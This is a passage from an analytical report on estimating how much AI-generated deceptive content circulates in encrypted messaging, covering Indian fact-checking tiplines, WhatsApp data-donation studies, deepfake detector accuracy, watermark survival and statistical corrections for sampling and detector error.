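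The submissions also followed the news. India's second wave of COVID-19 struck during the campaign, and messages about the disease outnumbered those about the election by 215 to 143. Meedan, the non-profit whose software Checkpoint used, looked at the most frequent requests to eight tiplines between 1 April and 15 May 2021. COVID-19 dominated the six in India, while political messages, mostly in support of President Bolsonaro, dominated the two in Brazil. A jump in election fakes sent to a tipline during a campaign may therefore mean only that people are paying more attention to the election.

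Shahi and Hale found that no user had sent claims to more than one organisation, and inferred that each tipline has its own audience. The evidence for this is thin, since only 59 of the 451 users sent more than one claim and the other 392 could not have appeared on two tiplines. Whether the audiences overlap is still worth studying, because some methods of estimating a hidden total depend on the overlap between lists.

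### A tipline for suspected deepfakes

India also has a tipline for AI-made material. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) opened it on 25 March 2024, according to TVNews4U (2024), less than a month before voting began in that year's general election. The unit accepts audio and video in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, but not images. It was first part of the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers, and is now part of the Trusted Information Alliance, according to the Stimson Center's *Pamposh Raina*, a profile of the unit's head.

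According to an account of the unit's work for the World Economic Forum (2024), staff review each file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection programs. If at least three of these indicate AI, the unit sends the file to outside forensic experts, then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the file. Requiring three programs to agree should reduce false alarms, but a fake that only one or two programs detect never reaches the experts.

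By the end of the election, the tipline had received "hundreds" of different audio and video files. The account gives neither an exact total nor the percentage that was AI-made. Raina told Context that most of the flagged content had been manipulated with simple methods, though some had an element of AI. So even among people who suspected a deepfake strongly enough to ask, most were looking at ordinary editing. According to Arunn, Singh and colleagues in *Synthetic Media and Deepfakes*, almost a third of what the unit received during the election was about the election.

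Most of the files were videos, but in many of them the AI-made part was the sound, laid over real or crudely edited pictures. The unit saw more videos with synthetic audio tracks than full deepfakes, so counting files by type would make video look like the main problem, while counting what the AI had produced would point to audio. Audio was also more common in a wider collection. *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, covers 133 election deepfakes from 30 countries, of which 69% had AI-made audio and 55% AI-made video, with many having both. The true share of audio among the DAU's files may be higher than its staff could tell, because background noise or music makes synthetic speech harder for detection programs to identify.

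### From submissions to circulation

Even an exact percentage from a tipline would not be the percentage in circulation. Suppose that a general tipline, open to any kind of message, finds that 30% of the items it receives are AI-made. Suppose also that AI-made items are five times as likely as others to be submitted, perhaps because they look odd. These numbers would fit:

| | In circulation | Chance of submission | Submitted |
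|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made items | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Other items | 3,500 | 2% | 70 |
| All items | 3,800 | | 100 |
| AI-made share | 7.9% | | 30% |

The share in circulation is about 8%, roughly a quarter of what the tipline shows. In general, if *s* is the AI-made share of submissions and AI-made items are *r* times as likely to be submitted as others, then

share in circulation = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

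With *s* at 30%, the answer depends almost entirely on *r*:

| *r* | Share in circulation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 4% |

The first row is plausible. If AI-made fakes are more convincing than other fakes, people will forward them to a tipline less often, and the raw percentage will be too low.

Researchers could estimate *r* by repeating the Checkpoint comparison with newer data. They would label a sample of items from public groups as AI-made or not, then see what fraction of each kind also reached the tipline. They could not safely apply the result to private chats, however, because *r* changes with the number of people who see an item. If each viewer has a probability *q* of forwarding it to the tipline, the chance that at least one of *n* viewers does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Take *q* to be 1 in 1,000 for ordinary items and 5 in 1,000 for AI-made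 ones:

| Viewers | Ordinary item arrives | AI-made item arrives | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.3% | 1.6 |

Viewers are five times as suspicious of the AI-made item in every row, but its advantage in reaching the tipline almost disappears when items go viral, because nearly all viral items reach the tipline whether or not they are AI-made. An analyst who measured *r* as 1.6 on viral images and applied it to messages that only a few people saw would correct far too little.

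One way around this is to count every submission, including duplicates, instead of counting each item once. The ratio then stays at five regardless of audience size. But the corrected figure is a share of viewings, not of items, so one fake seen by a million people would count as much as a million fakes each seen by one person.

### What changes the submission rate

Publicity affects how many people know a tipline's number and who they are. PROTO advertised Checkpoint most heavily in Hindi and English, and those two languages made up 82% of the messages with checkable claims. Advertising that brings in more of everything raises the volume without changing the AI-made share, but news about deepfakes can raise that share. Suppose that in the example above, a television story about a faked video makes people twice as likely to forward AI-made items to the tipline and no more likely to forward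 anything else. The tipline then receives 60 AI-made items and 70 others. The AI-made share rises from 30% to 46%, though what people are circulating has not changed.

A tipline's stated remit has an even larger effect. Checkpoint asked for misleading content about the election. At its launch, the DAU asked for audio and video that could mislead on matters of public importance, a remit that excludes synthetic photographs like Mark's. People can also tell from the DAU's name that it wants suspected deepfakes. Almost everyone who uses it has therefore already guessed that AI may be involved, so the AI-made share of its submissions mostly measures how accurate those guesses are.

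Tiplines are also less likely to receive the best fakes, because people have less reason to suspect them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher who works with the DAU on some cases, told The New York Times in 2024 that "we're catching the bad deepfakes" and that more sophisticated ones might go undetected.

One-to-one scams are the least likely kind of deception to reach a tipline. A target who trusts the scammer has no reason to ask a stranger about his messages, and one who comes to doubt him might be too ashamed to ask. A message like "good morning, my love" also contains no claim for a fact-checker to check. One of the 2021 tips was about home credit fraud, and in another, someone pleaded to talk to a person because the matter was serious. The checkers marked both as out of scope. That was reasonable for a fact-checking service, but anyone who later counted the verdicts would not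 see that either case was a possible fraud.

Tiplines do pick up the public part of some scams. In one quarterly report, the DAU found that most of the AI-manipulated media it had received used famous people to promote fake gaming apps and financial platforms, according to Arunn and colleagues. Such a video goes to many people at once, and any of them can forward it to a tipline. These submissions can show which celebrities and platforms scammers are currently using, but not how many viewers then messaged a "financial adviser" or what they lost.

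### Early warning, new formats and trends

A tipline can draw attention to a rumour well before anyone has a verdict, because a fast-growing group of near-duplicate submissions is itself a warning. For the checkable text claims on Checkpoint, half of all submissions arrived within five hours on average, while checkers needed nearly three days in 2021.

The potential effect of warnings is less certain. Kazemi and colleagues calculated that 38.9% of image shares in the public groups came after the image had reached the tipline, so instant fact-checks would have affected at most that proportion. But they also found that 80% of the most-shared images reached the tipline before the public groups, which means every public share of those images came afterwards. The two findings are hard to reconcile, so the 38.9% is best treated as a rough figure.

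Tiplines are also good at finding new formats, because a single example is enough to reveal one. The DAU's staff noticed that many simple edits now came with AI voices, a combination that a study limited to face-swaps would have missed. They also passed examples to ElevenLabs, a company that makes voice-generation software, and it banned a series of users. Neither WhatsApp nor ElevenLabs could easily have linked files in encrypted chats to those users' accounts on its own.

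Tiplines are most promising for measuring trends, since an analyst can follow a trend without knowing *r*. The odds that a submission is AI-made, meaning the number of AI-made items divided by the number of others, equal *r* times the odds in circulation. If *r* stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out when the analyst divides the second year's odds by the first year's. If the AI-made share of submissions rose from 30% to 45%, the odds in circulation would have nearly doubled, whether *r* stayed at 2 or at 10.

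The best recent Indian figures come from published fact-checks rather than tipline submissions, so they also depend on what editors choose to check. BOOM, a fact-checking outlet, found that AI-generated content made up 8.35% of what it debunked in 2024 and 20.5% in 2025. If *r* were constant, the odds in circulation would have risen 2.8 times. But the number of AI-related checks only doubled, from 108 to 219. The percentage rose faster because BOOM's total output fell from roughly 1,290 checks to 1,070. Alt News' *Deepfakes and AI supercharged disinformation & propaganda in 2025 like never before* (2026) reports 39 checks of AI-generated videos or images in 2025, up from seven in 2024. Alt News says it counted only items important enough to check, and a newsroom's judgment of importance can shift when AI becomes a big story.

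At least some of this rise is probably real, because the generators became much cheaper and better, but its size is much less certain. Figures from elsewhere may also have a different denominator. In *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race*, Gonzales and Chua (2025) report that 11 of 35 altered claims (31%) in the Philippines' 2025 election campaign probably involved deepfakes, whereas BOOM's 20.5% is a share of everything it debunked.

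A tipline could produce a much better series by keeping its remit and languages fixed, publishing how many items it receives each month, and checking a random sample of them for AI, including those its fact-checkers would normally set aside. *r* could still drift as fakes improve and the public grows warier, so the series would need to be compared with public groups again every year or so. The DAU's archive may provide enough data to start such a series. *What is the DAU* (2026), from Tattle, which built the unit's tools, describes work on how to release the unit's data ethically, including interviews with potential users.

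## What do messages donated by users show?

In data donation, users consent to share copies of their own messages with researchers. These include messages that nobody questioned, which tiplines miss because people send them only the messages they find suspicious. Data donation can also reach private groups as well as public ones. This matters because, as *Synopsis* (2025) notes, most WhatsApp messages go to one person or to a small private group.

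Much of the evidence comes from one tool, WhatsApp Explorer, which researchers have used mainly in northern India. The messages date from 2023 and 2024, when generative models were cruder than they are now.

### How a donation works

Garimella and Chauchard (2024), in *WhatsApp Explorer*, set out the procedure they built for India and Brazil:

1. A surveyor from a local firm visits a possible donor in person and invites them to join a study of social media use.
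2. The surveyor hands over a flyer that names the researchers, explains how they remove personal data and tells donors how to withdraw.
3. A donor who agrees scans a QR code with WhatsApp, as if linking the account to a computer. The surveyor never handles the phone or sees any messages.
4. The tool lists the donor's groups and preselects those with at least four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks. The donor can untick any of them. One-to-one chats never appear on the list, and the donor can't add them.
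5. The tool copies up to two months of past messages and two months of future ones. Software replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes before storing the text.
6. Software computes a fingerprint (a hash) of every picture and video, which lets the researchers find copies of the same item in different donors' groups.
7. Software then blurs faces and number plates. The researchers may keep an item unblurred if it appeared in at least five groups and contains no personal data. Staff check the results by hand before any analysis begins.

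When a user donates a group's messages, the other members have not consented. The median group in the Indian pilot had 104 members, so one person's agreement releases the messages of about a hundred others. Garimella and Chauchard rely on removing personal data to make this acceptable, but concede that no removal process is perfect.

Blurring faces protects people but also destroys evidence. If somebody had posted Mark's photograph in a donated group, the researchers would have kept a copy with the face blurred, and nobody could have checked whether the face was synthetic. Only widely shared items are left unblurred, so the method preserves better evidence of mass deception than of targeted deception.

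### What donors share and what they keep

In August 2023 Garimella and Chauchard tried to recruit randomly chosen residents of one district in Uttar Pradesh, India. Fewer than 15% of the people they contacted donated any messages, but more than half had no smartphone, had no mobile data or hardly used WhatsApp. Some groups, such as young men, were almost three times as willing to donate. The researchers switched to quotas, under which many surveyors each recruit a few donors near their own homes to meet demographic targets. Quotas keep the sample varied, but people who share their chats may still differ from people who refuse.

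Donors then choose among their groups, after the tool has already ruled out most of their conversations. The two pilots recorded how much remained:

| Average per donor | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one chats | 140.2 | 171.4 |
| Groups | 15.9 | 23.2 |
| Groups eligible for donation | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Groups donated | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Indian donors shared 86% of the groups they were allowed to donate, which suggests they were willing to take part. But those groups made up less than 2% of their conversations. The 14% they withheld could also matter more than its size suggests, because donors would probably leave out groups that embarrassed them.

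### Fewer than a dozen items in 2,000

*Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an early draft by Garimella on rural India, provides the main count of AI-made items. About 400 users donated more than a million items from over 1,000 groups. A manual check of about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had labelled as forwarded many times between August and October 2023 found that fewer than a dozen were AI-made, or at most 0.55%.

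Some of the AI-made items were deceptive. Several pictures supposedly showed a new railway station in the city of Ayodhya, and another showed Israeli soldiers moving through Gaza. A video with a lip-synced, muscular Hindu monk spread hatred of Muslims. Others were hardly attempts to deceive, including a satirical picture of Gandhi, images of muscular gods, an erotic video and some inspirational clips. The share of viral items that were both AI-made and deceptive was therefore even lower than the share that were AI-made.

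During the 2024 election, Garimella gave a slightly higher figure, saying in BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* that "maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated". The two figures are compatible, because even if the 2,000 items were a perfect random sample, finding 11 AI-made ones would be consistent with a true share of about 0.3% to 1%. The researchers had also collected newer messages by the time of the interview.

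Garimella concluded that generative AI was not a major tool of electoral influence in India. The ruling BJP already had a large network of people making and distributing content on WhatsApp, so cheaper production added little. This is a reasonable reading of what went viral in 2023. But Garimella expects AI's real contribution to be personalised and targeted messages, and counting messages that were forwarded many times can't test that.

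*Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified 12.33% of election images on X, a public platform, as AI-generated, more than twenty times the share in the Indian draft. The two studies covered different countries and periods and used different methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of encryption.

Two larger collections in Uttar Pradesh followed. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella's *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) used more than five million messages that 3,500 people donated between October 2023 and June 2024. Nemani and Garimella's *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 5.5 million messages from 3,127 donors, covering April to September 2024. Neither study labelled items as AI-made, so neither provides a newer count of them. CORDIS's *Polarizing Chats?*, an EU progress report covering the period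 to the end of 2024, describes a further collection in India and Brazil as still in preparation.

### What a count of zero can rule out

The hand check found no AI-written text at all. How much a zero like that can establish depends on the number of items checked. Suppose that a share *p* of all viral items is AI-made and that each item checked is an independent draw. The chance of finding none in 2,000 is

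(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰

The chance of finding no cases falls to 5% when the true share, *p*, is about 0.15%. A count of zero would therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 0.15%, since the check would have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one case if *p* were any higher. When the count is zero, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives approximately the same bound.

The bound for text is looser, because only some of the 2,000 items were texts. If 300 were, the bound would be 3/300, or 1%. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every AI-made item. If the checker recognises only half of them, the bound doubles, and according to the draft, AI-written Hindi may have been impossible to tell apart from human-written Hindi.

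It is also doubtful that the messages are independent, because groups differ in what their members post. Nemani and Garimella found that 22% of sexual content had been forwarded many times, compared with about 1% of all messages, and traced this to six very active groups. If one member of a group likes posting AI-made pictures of gods, a sample will contain many such pictures if it includes that group and may contain none if it doesn't.

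Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent items would carry as much information as the clustered sample:

equivalent items = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of items, *m* is the number from each group, and *ρ* measures how alike items from the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if each group's items are either all AI-made or all not. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, 74,037 viral messages came from 2,364 groups, or about 31 per group. If 2,000 items were clustered to the same degree, a count of zero would mean:

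| *ρ* | Equivalent independent items | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.05 | 800 | 0.37% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 1.5% |

None of these studies reports *ρ* for AI-made items, so the bound could easily be several times higher than 0.15%. Even using the last row, AI-made items would be a small minority of what went viral in these groups in 2023.

### What people forwarded instead

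If so little viral content was AI-made, what was the rest? Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, used the same tool in three countries and hand-checked 1,391 much-forwarded messages:

| | Donors | Viral messages | Misinformation | Misinformation already debunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 31 men from one village | 604 | 26% | 60 of 158 items |
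| Indonesia | 74 university students | 177 | 30.5% | 17 of 53 items |
| Colombia | 75 people, mostly from a research database | 610 | 10.5% | 20 of 64 items |

These percentages can't be used to rank the countries, because the samples, such as villagers in Jharkhand and students in Java, differ in far more than nationality. The Indian sample had no Muslim donors, and the researchers think the Colombian sample may lean left and be unusually well educated. The study also has no category for AI-made content.

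The last column is still useful for thinking about uplift. Fact-checkers had already debunked about a third of the misinformation. Some of the same health claims and scare stories had been circulating for eight years, since 2016, so they didn't need a generative model to keep spreading. Other group members also offered little resistance for AI to overcome, correcting only two of the 275 false items.

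### Estimating spread from a few groups

An item that appears in three donated groups has probably passed through many others. Liu and colleagues tried to estimate how many, using a model with four steps:

1. Fingerprints reveal which donated groups received an item, and when.
2. An algorithm infers which group probably passed the item to which. The shorter the delay between two appearances, the likelier the link.
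3. The researchers assume that the full spread has the shape of a tree, in which each group passes the item to *b* others and this repeats for *h* rounds. They also assume that the data include each group with a probability of 2%. They then look for the *b* and *h* that best explain the fragments they can see.
4. They combine the resulting number of groups with the sizes of real groups to estimate how many people the item reached.

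By this estimate, harmful messages (misinformation, hate speech and propaganda) reach about five times as many people as normal messages and nearly twice as many as other viral ones. The second comparison is fairer because a fact-checker looked for harmful content only among items that people had already forwarded many times. The gap between harmful and normal messages is therefore partly a result of how the harmful ones were selected.

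The ratios are more trustworthy than the totals. A complete tree contains 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ʰ groups. Putting the study's average values into this formula, for three assumptions about the share of groups observed, gives roughly:

| Share of groups observed | Groups reached by misinformation | Groups reached by unlabelled messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,570 | 330 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 770 | 170 | 4.5 |
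| 5% | 310 | 70 | 4.5 |

The ratio barely changes, but the total for misinformation changes fivefold. The 2% figure is also a rough guess, based on recruiting about 1% of each village. An item that reaches 770 groups has surely spread beyond the village, and the 3,500 donors were about one in 60,000 of the state's 220 million people. So the true share observed could be far below 2%, which would make the totals too low.

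Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks where they knew the true values. Its errors were at most about 13% for *b* and 25% for *h*. But the simulation sampled groups evenly across the network, whereas the real donors came from clusters of neighbours. The researchers acknowledge that sampling groups evenly is a strong assumption.

If items were labelled as AI-made or not, the same method could test whether AI-made items spread further than others. It would not work for personal messages, because it discards anything that appeared in only one donated group.

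### Can software label the rest?

Five million messages are too many to read by hand, so researchers would like a model to label them. Nemani and Garimella tested how well models label several kinds of content by comparing the models' labels with the majority vote of local annotators. Forty annotators labelled 16,379 messages, with at least three people judging each one.

They report F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases that the software finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

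| Label | F1 score | F1 after correcting for rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Misleading claims | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Content about caste | 0.16 | 0.33 |

A score of 0.26 is poor. Software would get it if, for example, it found 55% of the misleading messages but only 17% of the messages it flagged were misleading. The last column gives results after the researchers balanced the data by adding artificial examples of the rarer class. That helped a good deal, but not enough for the software to replace human judges. Rewording the model's instructions did not meaningfully improve the results.

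The labels are one source of error. Annotator agreement was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and some annotators considered content ordinary that the researchers saw as plainly hateful. Whether a picture is AI-made is at least a matter of fact, but a majority vote can still be wrong if the picture fools all three judges.

For many labels, the models also did better on viral messages than on others, probably because viral messages are blunter. A detector that does well on viral messages could therefore do much worse on ordinary conversation, so researchers would need to test it on both.

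### Why Carol's messages would not appear

Even if Carol had donated her data, the tool would have excluded her chat with Mark because it had only two participants. A fake investment club with thirty members would be eligible, but she could untick it. If she shared it, the hand check would probably still miss its messages, because scammers who write for one group don't need anyone to forward them.

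Only about 1% of donated messages carry the "forwarded many times" label. If 0.5% of those and 5% of the others were AI-made, the overall share would be almost 5%, about ten times the share found in the hand check. The result of that check would still have been the same.

Scams like Carol's are rare, so including one-to-one chats would not be enough to measure them. If one user in 100,000 is in the middle of such a scam, a random sample would need about 300,000 donors to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The largest of these collections had 3,500 donors. Researchers would also have to persuade people to donate their most private conversations.

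Ordinary group messages are more realistic to study. Nemani and Garimella already have a random 5% sample of the messages that were not forwarded many times, about 218,000 in all. Hand-checking a few thousand of these for AI-made pictures and audio would give the first estimate of how common such content is in everyday group chat, at least where blurring has left enough to examine.

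## How can researchers tell whether a message was made with AI?

Any count of AI-made items, whether from donors, a tipline or a public platform, depends on labelling each item correctly. Researchers can judge an item by eye or ear, analyse it with software, check whether the file carries a mark of its origin, or look for outside evidence, such as the original photograph.

Two numbers describe how well a detection method works: sensitivity, the share of AI-made items it labels as AI-made, and specificity, the share of other items it labels as not AI-made. A useless method can still have high accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 image detectors on 100 difficult pictures, 79 of them fake. A program that called every picture fake would have been 79% accurate, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

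### What people can see and hear

Ordinary viewers can tell whether some material was made with AI more reliably than by guessing, but they do hardly better than guessing on the newest material. These findings come from three experiments, reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) and *DF26* (2026), in which Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues tested recent video generators.

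| Material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Still images, 2025 | 76% | 74% |
| Deepfake videos, February 2026 | 72% | 79% |
| Silent five-second clips from seven recent generators, September 2026 | 52.6% | 76.0% |

The last row probably reflects better fakes. On two other collections of deepfakes that Shykula and colleagues used, sensitivity was 74.5% and 69.8%, while accuracy on real videos was similar across all the collections. The choice of pictures matters too. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) deliberately used difficult ones, and 165 people averaged only 54% accuracy. Asking people how sure they are would not help much, because viewers in the February 2026 experiment were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, even though they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues,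 2024) cites research showing that people barely beat guessing on text.

Unlike the people in these experiments, Carol was not looking for fakes, so her sensitivity to a fake Mark was probably lower than any in the table.

False alarms are a bigger problem for counting. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 videos in a donated sample are AI-made. Viewers with the accuracy in the last row would catch about five and wrongly flag about 238 others. The hand check of viral Indian messages found fewer than a dozen AI-made items in 2,000, so its specificity must have been above 99%. A checker that cautious may well have missed some convincing fakes.

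### Detectors on material from real circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of detectors on circulating material. It uses 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly on social media. The free detectors did badly, with AUCs from 0.43 to 0.63. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The same detectors had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data their developers used.

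Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues report accuracy, sensitivity and the share of flags that were correct, from which one can work out specificity:

| Best commercial detector | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% | about 79% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | about 93% |
| Images | 82% | 71% | about 99% |

The audio row probably overstates the detectors' accuracy. When analysts could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the detectors were scored partly against their own results. However, people had flagged these items because they were hard to judge, and a detector might make fewer mistakes on ordinary holiday videos.

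Later tests suggest that the gap between free and paid tools has narrowed for some material. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, reached 81% accuracy on the same images by tuning a simple open detector. But Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents up to September 2025. The best academic and government tools had an AUC of only about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. Paid tools generally did better, though they had trouble too.

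Detectors struggle with circulating files partly because those files have lost detail. About 87% of the images that Lin and colleagues used were at 720p or 480p resolution, probably because platforms shrink uploads. Compression can erase the faint patterns that detectors look for. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that ordinary JPEG compression significantly reduced performance. In the 2024 collection, background music also cut the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18 points, even after the researchers had retrained them on similar material.

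Detectors also go out of date. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, which had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on an existing set of deepfakes but only 0.44 to 0.70 on clips from newer generators. Researchers therefore can't safely use an accuracy figure from 2024 to correct a count made in 2026.

These errors can also enter the published fact-checks that analysts count. The free detection platform DeepFake-o-meter lists AFP and the Indian outlet Vishvas News among its users and warns that its methods are research prototypes that may give inaccurate results. Careful fact-checkers treat such a result as one clue among several.

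### Which marks survive a messaging app

Some generators label their own output with provenance metadata, a watermark, or both. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to the file, of how it was made and edited. The main standard is C2PA. A watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people can't see but matching software can find. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 adds both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark, and Google's Nano Banana 2 adds SynthID.

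The two fare differently on the way to a phone:

| What someone does with the picture | Metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the original file as a document | Survives | Survives |
| Sends it as a photo, which the app compresses | Lost unless the app copies it into the new file | May survive, but weaker |
| Forwards the compressed photo | Already lost, in most cases | Little further damage if the app passes on the same file |
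| Takes a screenshot | Lost | May survive |
| Films the screen with another phone | Lost | Less likely to survive |

Metadata is easily lost because it is stored separately from the image's pixels. A screenshot looks the same as the original but is a new file without the original's metadata. A watermark is embedded in the pixels, so it can survive when the image is saved as a new file, but blurring, cropping or photographing the image at an angle disturbs the watermark's pattern. A cloned voice on a live phone call usually leaves no file to inspect.

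Plain text carries no metadata once someone copies it into a chat. A developer can still watermark text by making the model slightly more likely to choose words from a secret list. If half of all words are on the list, a 20-word message with 15 of them is suspicious, but human writing would contain at least 15 about 2% of the time. In a 200-word message, 150 listed words would almost never occur by chance. A message like "Good morning, my love" is far too short to test. Rewording a message with a second model could also remove the pattern.

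Finding a mark is strong evidence that AI was involved, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. If 60% of AI-made pictures started with a watermark and half of those watermarks survived, a search would find only 30% of the AI-made pictures. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that these schemes depend on voluntary adoption. Someone misusing an open-weight model at home has no reason to add a mark. A count of marks therefore gives only a minimum and misses the operators who take the most care to hide.

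### Looking for the original

The most convincing proof that a video has been altered is usually the original. The analysts in Chandra and colleagues' study searched for earlier copies of each item, compared clips with full-length recordings and read fact-checkers' reports. They also looked for physical signs, such as lips that didn't match the words. The team leader reviewed a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of those for videos, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images.

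That is the best available evidence on how well people can label circulating material, and it is encouraging. But it measures agreement between analysts, who can make the same mistake. The team also excluded every item it labelled "unknown". That is reasonable when testing detectors, but in a prevalence study it could remove the fakes that are too convincing to identify.

Context is much less useful for private messages. Researchers can check a politician's speech against the original and many witnesses, but Mark's text has no original to compare it with. If nobody can find his photograph elsewhere online, it may be synthetic, or the operator may have stolen it from a private account. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit, had the full text of the scams but could not separate human from AI-written messages or estimate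 how much AI contributed.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Researchers can still get a useful total from an imperfect detector if they know how often it errs. Suppose that a share *p* of messages is AI-made. The detector flags some of these correctly and some of the others wrongly, so

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

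true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6% of messages, the true share is

(0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75 = 1.3%

In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 133 would be AI-made. The detector would flag 107 of those and 493 others, so more than four in five flags would be wrong.

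The result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True share if the detector flags 6% |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | −1.4% |
| 0.94 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.96 | 2.6% |
| 0.97 | 3.9% |

An error of two points in the false alarm rate can triple the estimate or push it below zero. A negative share is impossible, and it would mean that false alarms alone should have flagged more than 6% of messages. Sensitivity matters much less. Changing it from 0.80 to 0.70 or 0.90 moves the estimate only to 1.5% or 1.2%, because almost every message in the sample can produce a false alarm, while only the few fakes can be missed.

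Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within two percentage points takes about 460 items known not to be AI-made, and measuring it to within half a point takes about 7,300. These items also need to resemble the sample in language, subject and compression, since a detector that rarely errs on sharp studio portraits may often err on blurry forwarded images. Old messages are a good source of such items. Almost none of the pictures that the Checkpoint tipline received in 2019 can have come from a modern image generator, so nearly every flag among them would be a false alarm.

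### Estimating a share without labelling any message

Language models use some words much more often than people do, so researchers studying text can use word frequencies instead of labelling individual messages.

In an invented example, "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 30 of every 1,000 AI-written ones. In a large collection of unknown origin, it appears in 3.9 per 1,000. The AI-written share that would produce this frequency is

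(3.9 − 1) / (30 − 1) = 10%

The same correction applies here, with the word treated as a very poor detector. Its sensitivity is only 3%, so it is almost useless for judging a single sentence, but the difference in how often it appears is easy to measure across a million sentences.

Liang and colleagues combined many such words in their 2024 study of the reviews that scientists write of papers submitted to AI conferences. The method has four steps:

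1. Collect sentences from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote, and have a model write reviews of the same kind.
2. Measure how often each adjective occurs in the human sentences and in the AI ones. These frequencies give the probability of any sentence *x* under human writing, *P*(*x*), and under AI writing, *Q*(*x*).
3. Treat the unknown collection as a mixture in which a share *α* of sentences is AI-written. The probability of each sentence is then (1 − *α*)*P*(*x*) + *αQ*(*x*).
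4. Choose the *α* that makes the whole collection most probable.

The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text whose true AI share they knew. Its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of that share, even for conferences the method had not seen, whereas the best sentence-by-sentence classifier was off by up to 11.2 points. At one large conference, the estimated AI share rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% in 2024.

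In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to 687,241 complaints about financial companies sent to an American regulator. The estimated share of AI-assisted text rose from 1.5%, the false-positive level, to 15.3% in August 2023, then only to 17.7% a year later. They caution that the rise may appear to have slowed because newer models are harder to detect. Much AI-assisted writing is honest, as these complaints illustrate, so finding AI text in a group chat does not establish deception.

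The main danger is a mismatch in style. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied the method to scientific abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and still estimated an average AI share of 4.4%, and 17% for economics and management. Some human writers had always used the words that models later favoured. Comparing each country and field with its own earlier writing made the false results much more even across countries and fields, but did not reduce their average.

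A study of scam messages would likewise have to compare new Hindi investment pitches with older ones, and it would need thousands of them. Chat messages also contain few adjectives, so each message provides little evidence.

### How much malicious email AI writes

Researchers have come closest to measuring AI-written deception at scale in email. A team from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They ran detectors on individual emails and used those sent before ChatGPT's release to measure false alarms.

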